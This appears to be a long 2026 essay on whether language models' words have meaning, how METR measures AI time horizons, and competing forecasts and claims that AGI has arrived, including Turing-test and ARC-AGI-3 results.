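A theory that combines causes with structure is stronger. The philosopher Nicholas Shea illustrates this with place cells, brain cells that each fire when a rat is in a particular spot in a maze. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate one another, so the connections between the cells match the maze's layout, and the rat uses this match to plan its route. The same structure would match many other things, but it is about the maze because each cell is causally linked to a spot there.

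Causal history and use could also help settle what a model's internal states refer to when structure alone leaves it open. Putnam could make "Ann" stand for the nurse without changing the truth of any sentence, but people used the name for the girl, and that use is part of what produced the text. In Llama 2, the vectors for places carry information about where the places are. If they carry it because travellers and mapmakers recorded the real locations, and if the model relies on it to answer questions about routes, then the model meets much the same standard as the rat. The second condition is harder to establish, since the orbit and Othello experiments showed that a network can carry information without putting it to general use.

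*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), which describes grounding in terms of "referential profiles", also links reference more closely to structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière had treated relations among words as the wrong kind of thing to provide reference. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* suggests that if a model's states refer at all, it is because people's use of words for things has left traces in the relations among words, and training turns those traces into stable numerical relations. People write that someone burned a hand on the kettle, waited for it to cool, or forgot to switch it on, and these sentences fit together because kettles get hot. This plausibly explains how information gets from kettles into a model, but it does not by itself explain why that information counts as reference. Explaining that requires a further condition, such as selection or use.

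### Getting round the problem instead of solving it

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, deny that any of this gives models meanings of their own. They hold that models get round the symbol grounding problem by using content that people have already grounded. To make this claim precise, they describe two routes from a person's question to a set of statements about the world.

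On the human route, someone with a question consults reliable content, such as a book or a chart, and interprets it. The result is the set of statements an ideally careful reader could draw from it. On the machine route, the person writes a prompt and a program cuts it into tokens. A trained model then produces more tokens, which the person interprets. People also have a direct link to the world through experience, which the machine route lacks.

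An answer is sound when every statement on the machine route is also on the human one:

*P*(machine) ⊆ *P*(human)

A *hallucination* is a statement by a model that a careful reader could not conclude from the model's source. Suppose a girl's temperature chart reads 38.5°C at eight o'clock and 37.4°C at noon. A careful reader can conclude that she had a fever at eight and that her temperature then fell. If a model summarising the chart writes that her temperature fell because she took paracetamol, the reason is a hallucination even if she did take it, because nothing on the chart supports it. If the thermometer was faulty and she never had a fever, a statement by the model that she had one at eight would be false, but it would not be a hallucination, because the chart supports it.

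The definition also explains why vague prompts are dangerous. Nurses on two wards may type the same question, "Does the girl in bed 4 have a fever?", about two different girls. A model given only those words can safely answer only with statements that are in both nurses' sets. If one girl has a fever and the other doesn't, neither "yes" nor "no" is in both sets, so the model should ask which ward the girl is on.

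This account of reliability is useful, though it oddly implies that a model that never answers never hallucinates. It gives much less support to the claim about grounding. The last step of the machine route is defined as a person's interpretation of the output, and the diagram contains no link from the model to the world. Drawing the routes this way nearly rules out in advance that the model could mean anything by itself. Floridi and colleagues are right that models have no direct access to the world and that models' competence derives from human experience. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept these facts, but they distinguish depending on people to *acquire* a meaning from depending on people to *have* one. A child who learns "uranium" at school depends on others only to acquire its meaning.

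Harnad has an answer to the uranium example. In his paper on GPT-4, published in a journal in 2025, he calls verbal grounding parasitic on direct sensorimotor grounding. A schoolchild can learn "uranium" or "zebra" from words because she has already grounded other words directly, which a text-only model has not done. Harnad thinks only a system that could pass T3, by doing everything people can do, would have the direct grounding that verbal grounding requires.

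Harnad is right that the uranium example does not automatically extend from some words to all. But his dictionary argument doesn't show that the direct grounding must lie in the same system. He has a reason to think it must, since he holds that meaning also involves what it feels like to understand, and one system can't get that feeling from another. Without that reason, the requirement looks much too strong. It is unclear why a robot that could find, fill and pour from any kettle should mean nothing by "kettle" because it couldn't dance or tell a convincing lie.

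### "The kettle is hot"

Three machines produce the same sentence. A text-only model, trained only on prediction, writes it in the middle of a story. A chatbot trained with feedback writes it to a user who says she switched her kettle off a minute ago. A third model, with input from a camera and a thermometer, writes it to report the temperature of a kettle in the ward kitchen. The entries apply each theory to these cases, which the theory's supporters did not discuss.

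| Theory | Text-only model | Feedback-trained chatbot | Model with camera and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière: selection for carrying information | Doubtful, outside narrow areas such as games | Yes, if training rewarded accuracy about such things | Yes on the same grounds; the sensors add something only if training made use of them |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*: the same theory, read strictly | About which words occur together | About what people believe of kettles | Perhaps about the kettle, if success in handling it shaped the states |
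| Mandelkern and Linzen: borrowed reference | "Kettle" may refer to kettles | The same, and "the kettle" may pick up the user's | The same; the sensors aren't needed |
| Cappelen and Dever: full cognition | Less clear, since their case rests on chatbots | Yes, and it believes what it says | Yes |
| Shared structure with the right causes | Possible, if the model uses the structure | Possible, with the same proviso | Easier to establish, because the causal link is short |
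| Floridi and colleagues: circumvention | No | No | Outside their diagram; no, if people still supply the interpretation |
| Harnad: T3 | No | No | No, unless it belongs to a robot that passes T3 |

The columns also differ in ways that have little to do with theories of meaning. The story is about no particular kettle, so the text-only model could at best refer to kettles in general. The chatbot depends on the user to identify the kettle and to say whether it was ever on. Only the third model can detect that the user was wrong. It is unclear which part of that system does the referring. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the language model, to a planning component, or to the whole loop of model, memory and tools, and leave the question open. They also suggest that a model's states might have contents that match no human concept. A state that we label "hot" might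 track something closer to "people warn each other about touching this".

Some of the disagreements in the table are about facts that researchers can test. They can check whether any state inside the chatbot carries information about temperature, and whether changing that state changes the answer. They can check whether feedback training made the state follow the truth or the raters' opinions where these differ. They can also check whether the third model's report depends on the thermometer, or whether it would write "the kettle is hot" whatever the reading. The results could change the first, second and fifth rows.

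Other disagreements would remain even if every such test were complete. Floridi and colleagues, Harnad, and Coelho Mollo and Millière could agree on how the chatbot produced its sentence and still disagree about whether the sentence meant anything apart from what its readers take it to mean. They differ over whether a chain of reference may run entirely through other people and whether meaning has to involve feeling, which are disputes about what to call "meaning". Cappelen and Dever's dispute with their critics is partly of this kind too, since it depends on what we count as answering a question.

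Coelho Mollo and Millière give four standards for judging a theory of content for networks, so the choice between theories need not be arbitrary. A good theory should separate content from mere correlation, explain how a system can be in error, identify which internal states have the content, and help predict what happens when someone alters those states. Their appeal to history adds nothing by the last standard, because a trained model and an identical one produced by accident would respond the same way to every alteration. The case for including history therefore depends mainly on whether anything else can explain error, such as why "the kettle is hot" is a mistake when the kettle is cold.

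## 2019–2026: measured progress and forecasts of arrival

Philosophers who disagree about what a model's words refer to can still agree about what the model can do. The most quoted measure of this ability comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR rates a model by its *time horizon*, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent.

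### How METR estimates a time horizon

Test scores from different years are hard to compare because developers keep replacing easy tests with harder ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR put several tests on one scale by timing people on them. One set had 66 single-step jobs that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds. Another had research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. Gary Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes a longer task, writing a program that matches payments arriving from different time zones and currencies without counting any twice. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and human experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

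METR then gives the tasks to a model, and a computer scores the results. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline. One way to write it is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls with length. A program chooses the *h* and *b* that best fit the model's successes and failures. If *h* is one hour and *b* is 1, the model succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, 80 per cent of the time on 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of the time on four-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore 15 minutes. None of these figures describes how long the model itself works, which may be only a few minutes.

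### From seconds to a working week

GPT-2, from 2019, could do only tasks that take a person a few seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives most of the later figures in this table. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.5. The last figure is from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), and Faisal credits it to the news site The Information.

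| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The growth rate depends on which models one counts. In January 2026 METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole series but only 89 days for models released since 2024. Many people use four months for the recent trend, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update. In a year, a horizon grows about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months, eightfold if it doubles every four months, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks, since METR's previous set gave 109 days for the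 same recent period.

By early 2026 METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models precisely. To locate the 50 per cent point, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for that model's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite also had few tasks of the longest kind, and Cotra, who now works at METR, says the times humans need for them were more often guessed than measured. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated.

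In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time-horizon measure by adding much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the exponential trend continued but that models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

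Models' lack of a body, and of the grounding it might provide, doesn't explain why they do some of these tasks well and others badly, since programming, designing an evaluation and scoring an argument can all be done at a desk. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives the simpler explanation that models improve fastest where a computer can check each attempt, because developers can then reward successes automatically and in large numbers. A computer can test a program by running it, but it can't easily check whether an evaluation will be useful to METR's staff.

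### From twelve hours to a month

METR's original seven-month trend pointed to models that could do about 167 hours of human work, roughly a working month, by 2030, as Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* (2025) reported. We can repeat the calculation from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026. Since 167/12 is about 13.9, the horizon has to double 3.8 times:

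| Doubling time | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 7 months | 27 months | May 2028 |

Growth from 12 hours in February to about 40 in September comes to 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months, so the middle row has done best so far. The dates depend on several assumptions:

- **The starting figure is right.** With a four-month doubling time, starting from 5.3 hours delays the month-long horizon to October 2027. Starting from 66 hours would have brought it by July 2026.
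- **The pace continues.** METR's Megan Kinniment warned in 2025 that this would take better hardware, better software and enough training data, and that a shortage of any of them could slow progress.
- **Succeeding half the time is enough.** Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that, at the 50 per cent horizon, a model always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. More attempts help only with the middle third. At 80 per cent success, the best horizon in early 2026 was about 4 hours, which puts a month-long horizon in early 2028 at the four-month pace.
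- **The human times are fair.** METR's testers saw each codebase for the first time. A nurse on her first day might need an hour to work out why the readings from bed 4 look wrong, while a colleague who knows the faulty thermometer needs five minutes. Wiblin thinks people who know the software well might sometimes take a tenth of the time. If that were true throughout, the model would need another 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the four-month pace.
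- **A month of work resembles a long test.** Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real ones. Computers had to be able to score every task, no task involved working with anyone else, and few required saving a scarce resource or punished a single mistake. Most jobs that last a month do at least one of these things.
- **Programming is a guide to everything else.** METR's main tasks are in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and developers have worked harder on programming than on any other skill.

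The first four assumptions concern when models will complete half of a set of well-specified, month-long programming tasks. A forecast of AGI also requires the last two, for which the chart provides almost no evidence. Witkin goes further and says it is hard to identify anything of substance that the benchmark shows, partly because METR timed a small and biased sample of people. That seems too harsh, because errors in the human times could produce a rise from seconds to days only if they grew with task length. Such errors could still make any single horizon wrong by a large factor.

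### Naam's figures from real work

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argued in November 2026 that the chart greatly overstates what models can do at work. He used records that OpenAI and Google had published of how often AI agents completed tasks for the companies' own researchers. He found an 80 per cent success horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

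Naam compares these figures with METR-style horizons that he estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Among models METR has tested, the 80 per cent horizon doubles with about every five points on the index. The estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. By the same standard, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* was more than 100 times too high. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts. Richard Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* took up the argument as a reason to distrust such charts.

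Naam's claim about growth matters more than the size of the gap. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a delay of 20 months at one doubling every four months. That delay would keep growing only if AI also improves more slowly at real work than on the benchmark. The gap may be smaller, since Naam himself says that METR's testers may have taken up to ten times as long as specialists would. Allowing for all of that would leave a gap of about three or four times.

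OpenAI's own figures give a more mixed picture of growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports these estimated success rates:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they completed at a 23 per cent success rate more than doubled in seven months. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the four numbers gives a doubling time between 2.5 and 4.6 months, a range that includes METR's recent trend of about four months. Four numbers are not much to fit a curve to, and researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over. But on tasks of several hours, these data show no sign of the slow growth that Naam found at an 80 per cent success rate.

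The choice of success rate may explain much of the difference. Suppose an agent fails one task in ten whatever its length, because the request was unclear or a tool broke. We then multiply the curve by 0.9. For a model with *h* at one hour and *b* at 1, the 80 per cent horizon falls from 15 minutes to 7.5, and the 50 per cent horizon only from 60 minutes to 48. If the agent fails 15 per cent of tasks this way, the 80 per cent horizon is under four minutes. A few failures unrelated to length can therefore hide a lot of progress on long tasks. Naam says adjusting for such failures doesn't change his conclusions, but the adjusted figure depends heavily on how many he assumes.

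He is right that an employer who has to check everything an agent does would notice its failures, whatever caused them. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. An average horizon does not show these differences between tasks, and an employer would probably not keep a person whose work was this uneven.

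### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

All these extrapolations assume a steady doubling time, which could shorten if AI systems help to build their successors. METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks to look for evidence of this. Their report of 5 November 2026 concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. According to Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought the true factor could be between 1.3 and 3, and its best guess was that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

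Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that last figure. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the number that matters most for forecasting. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, whereas METR concluded that more computing power was not the cause. The acceleration will last only as long as the money does if spending is the cause, but if AI is the cause, each improvement could bring the next one sooner.

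METR has also tried a measure that doesn't depend on ever longer tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, had expenditure horizons from $0 to $3,300, and even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of only about 1 and 1.5 per cent. Easy gains were scarce because the models started from an entry that people had already improved many times. Newer models have appeared since.

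### What the forecasters are forecasting

Forecasts of AGI made in 2026 differ by more than twenty years, partly because forecasters mean different things by the term. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting political events. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, anyone can predict when a system will meet a list of published criteria. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has long given even odds that "minimal AGI" would arrive by about 2028, and in November 2026 he reportedly raised them. That month, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones.

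| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| The same, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes a text Turing test, resolves Winograd's kind of sentence, does well on a school mathematics exam and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
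| Metaculus, "general AI" | One system that passes a harder Turing test and tests of knowledge and programming, and can assemble a model car from instructions | October 2032 |
| Legg, "minimal AGI" | An agent that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do | 65 per cent before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI that rapidly improves AI | 2027 |

The Metaculus dates are from July 2026. The institute's panel gave an 80 per cent chance that most of its members would agree AGI existed before 2100, which implies a chance of roughly 40 per cent by 2050.

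Most of the forecasts in this table are compatible with one another. A machine might match a typical person at typical tasks in 2027 and still be worse than a very good tax lawyer or crossword editor, and falling short in even one such occupation is enough to fail the institute's definition. Metaculus's stricter question requires physical skill, which most current definitions of AGI leave out. Kokotajlo's milestone is not AGI by any of the other definitions, since an AI that does AI research extremely well might be poor at other work. He separately predicts that such an AI would become good at everything soon afterwards.

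Legg's reported change of mind followed a series of claimed mathematical results, which people have checked to very different degrees. OpenAI announced in September that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which a mathematics foundation offered a million dollars each. Benjamin Todd notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that nobody has formally validated the result and that doing so could take several years. In November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. He added that Anthropic then shortened the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If this is right, the remaining doubts are mainly about whether the statement in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis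 and whether the proof relies on any extra assumption. Mathematicians can check both much faster than they can read 76,000 lines, but a blog post doesn't show that they have.

Even a confirmed proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be odd evidence for minimal AGI, because typical people can't produce one. It would show that a machine can exceed everyone at one of the hardest things people do, as Deep Blue did at chess. Mathematics is much broader than chess, so the proof would be stronger evidence of other abilities. But computers can check answers in mathematics, and METR found models weakest on tasks where computers can't do this.

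In a survey of 475 people that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in 2025, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It is unclear what respondents counted as "current approaches". Training on problems with checkable answers, which was then spreading, could have seemed to them part of scaling or something new. Later events have weakened one common reason for doubting that current approaches are enough. Wiblin recalls that in late 2025 critics said agents would not be useful until they could learn continually or had some other major new component. Within two months programmers were handing whole projects to agents, although he could see no progress on any of the supposed obstacles.

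### Who forecast the last eighteen months best

Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts from 2024 and 2025 with what had happened by October 2026. He concludes that nearly everyone expected slower progress than occurred:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
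| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 per cent horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters about both tests. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Cotra's forecast failed even faster. In January 2026 she gave a median of 24 hours for the best 50 per cent horizon at the end of the year, with a 20 per cent chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March she thought her median was much too low, and by November the best estimate was near 40 hours.

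According to Todd, superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and he reads their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months". He estimates that progress has been 70 to 90 per cent as fast as *AI 2027* predicted, which makes the scenario a little too fast but still one of the most accurate forecasts.

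That does not mean we should believe whoever predicts the earliest date. Most of Todd's questions concern benchmarks and revenue, which tend to rise together, so they provide fewer independent tests than they seem to. Any forecaster who always expects rapid progress would look accurate after eighteen months of it, much as Simon looked wrong after the 1960s. Nearly everyone also expected AI to have little effect on total output or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right.

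Todd's comparison and Naam's are compatible. Todd shows that forecasters underestimated how quickly models would improve at tasks with a clear score, and Naam shows that a model with a high score can perform much worse at work. Recent evidence supports forecasts that benchmark scores will keep rising quickly. If a forecaster also gives a date for AGI, we should ask how she infers the ability to do jobs from benchmark scores, because the record Todd examined hardly tests that inference.

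## 2023–2026: the claim that AGI is already here, and what critics find missing

Some researchers say AGI has already arrived, though forecasters treat it as a future event. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema, that language models had achieved generality. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that people could program for many kinds of calculation, though it was slow and unreliable by later standards.

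In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, George Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas treats generality and skill as separate scales. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas thinks language made these models general, because predicting the next word well takes knowledge of whatever the text is about. By this standard, a machine could be general and bad at everything. Most people who ask whether AGI has arrived also want to know how good the machine is, and a later claim addresses that too.

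### The case made in Nature

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks published a commentary in Nature, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, arguing that it does. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, and look for both breadth and depth. Breadth means ability across fields such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means strong rather than superficial performance in those fields.

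Their standard for "well" is the level we accept in people. Erika Johnson, who wrote about the commentary for the University of California, explains that a machine therefore doesn't have to be perfect, master every subject, think as people do or surpass them. A nurse who can't read music and sometimes misreads a chart still has general intelligence, so similar gaps shouldn't disqualify a machine.

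Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the level of a Turing test. The second includes gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary discovery, which almost no humans achieve either. They conclude that the best language models have reached the first two.

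Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of Chen and colleagues' answers to objections, along with comments by philosophers. One objection is that models lack a body. Chen and colleagues reply that we would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They consider the demand for a body a human-centred bias. Daniel Story finds this puzzling because they had defined general intelligence by what humans can do, and some human tasks involve movement. Will Conner adds that Hawking had a body, and that many critics care about bodies only because an intelligent system has to respond to feedback from its surroundings.

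Story is right about the definition, though Chen and colleagues could fix it by limiting it to desk work, as many definitions of AGI now do. Conner's point about feedback doesn't require a body, since a program that runs its own code, reads the error message and tries again is also responding to feedback.

Chen and colleagues give a weaker answer to the objection that language models learn slowly, needing far more examples than children do. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays as well as one who took one year. That is true of a finished skill, but a nurse who moves to a new ward has to learn its routines within days, so learning quickly is part of the ability her job requires.

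Chen and colleagues also answer the complaint that models have no world model and therefore no genuine understanding. They say a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, for example whether the girl's reading would fall if someone removed her blankets. Ali Hasan points out that they don't address the conflict between this view and Searle's Chinese Room. Searle's room could produce correct answers to such questions about hamburgers. Searle would say their standard for ability leaves out understanding.

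### What the Turing tests measured

The best evidence for the lowest tier comes from Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not the Leon Bergen of the commentary.) They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then chose which one was human. Some models received instructions to play a *persona*, an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine in the 1,023 games:

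| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human significantly more often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and so more often than they picked the real person. Turing's forecast of a 30 per cent error rate was much easier to meet, and even ELIZA came within three points of it among the online participants.

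A common complaint is that five minutes is too short. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) reports a version of the game with no time limit. Participants needed more than five minutes, and only one mistook the language model for a person. Jones and Bergen repeated their own test with GPT-5 and Llama in games that always ran for 15 minutes. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, models passed as human in these longer conversations too. The two groups used different models and instructions, so time alone may not explain why their results differ.

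The results are less useful as evidence of intelligence. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success, but telling a model to use slang doesn't make it better at reasoning. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Benjamin Bergen himself says that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine is. Chen and colleagues' case therefore depends mostly on their second tier, where a machine has to get the right answer, not just seem human.

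### Where the dispute turns on functionalism

The American philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects first to the definition. He says that if "cognitive" tasks are those that require intelligence, defining intelligence by cognitive tasks is circular. He also thinks the definition is too broad, because an imitation of intelligence could meet it, just as pyrite would meet a definition of gold as a yellow metal. Listing the tasks easily avoids the circularity. The second objection is stronger, but a miner can tell pyrite from gold by weighing it, and Feser offers no further test that a perfect imitation of intelligence would fail.

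Feser thinks we don't need one, because we already know how the machines work. Like Searle, he holds that they respond only to the form of symbols. He compares them to stage magicians, whose methods could never produce real magic, however good the illusion. On this view, more training would only make the imitation more convincing.

The comparison with magic fails for abilities, because a magician only appears to saw his assistant in half, while a language model can write a program that actually runs. The comparison could still hold for understanding, but there it assumes that form alone can't produce understanding, which Searle's critics deny.

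Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the commentary's claim to *functionalism*, which he describes as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. He would say that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knew the law. He allows that the difference between behaving intelligently and being intelligent hardly matters for code, which can be judged by whether it runs. It matters more when a lonely person wants company or a writer describes police brutality, because the words are supposed to convey something the machine has not experienced.

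Salvaggio also says it is circular to build a machine to produce the signs of intelligence and then accept those signs as evidence of it. This is a fair warning about familiar tests, but researchers can respond by setting tasks created after the model was built. If the model solves them, its makers can't simply have trained it to produce those answers.

Philosophers usually define functionalism more specifically, as the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in responding to inputs, affecting other states and producing behaviour. On this view, what goes on inside the machine matters, but not what it is made of. Behaviourism is the view that only outward behaviour matters. Tim Maudlin's objection in Daily Nous counts against behaviourism. He imagines a look-up table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation. The table would pass any typed test, but nobody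 would call it intelligent.

A functionalist can agree, because the table has no internal states that interact in the right way. The table also couldn't exist, because even a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ sequences of 20 words, more than the number of atoms in the solar system. Maudlin accepts this, but says the table proves that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. He argues that we should also consider how a machine came to give its answers, as shoppers should inspect fruit more carefully if they know that somebody has been making convincing fakes. This is good advice, but it doesn't settle what an inspection of a language model would show.

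In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that similar behaviour can come from different processes. Pigeons, for instance, learned to tell photographs with people in them from those without, even in new pictures, but this did not mean they could reason more widely. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that current models lack it.

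A functionalist could accept this objection. Suppose that for a year a machine handled every chart on the ward as well as the best nurse, including those with unfamiliar illnesses and faulty thermometers. Feser would still deny that it was intelligent, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues would have a much weaker case, because they claim that the machine will fail.

### Claims after GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had called the release the beginning of the AGI era and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, quotes both men in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and notes that neither defined AGI or gave a test for it.

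OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came within days of these statements, but the AGI Society points out that a different, unreleased model produced it. Astra only helped put the proof into a form a computer could check. AGI is supposed to be one system with a wide range of abilities, so several systems with one ability each would not qualify, even if the same company built them all.

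The most quoted evidence about Astra itself was its score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, turn-based puzzle games on a two-dimensional grid. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, players get no instructions. They have to try moves, watch what changes, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The score compares the number of actions a machine takes with the number people take, so a machine that tries everything at random scores badly even if it eventually succeeds.

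ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by people who completed it, which excludes those who gave up. Humans can solve all the games, though not every person solves every game. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score about 48 per cent on the public games.

### Why the same model scored 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

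A *harness* is the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers. ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses on a private set of games, at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Under the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, so it could waste time working things out again. The Provider Adapter also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning, which suggests that better memory helped more than longer thinking.

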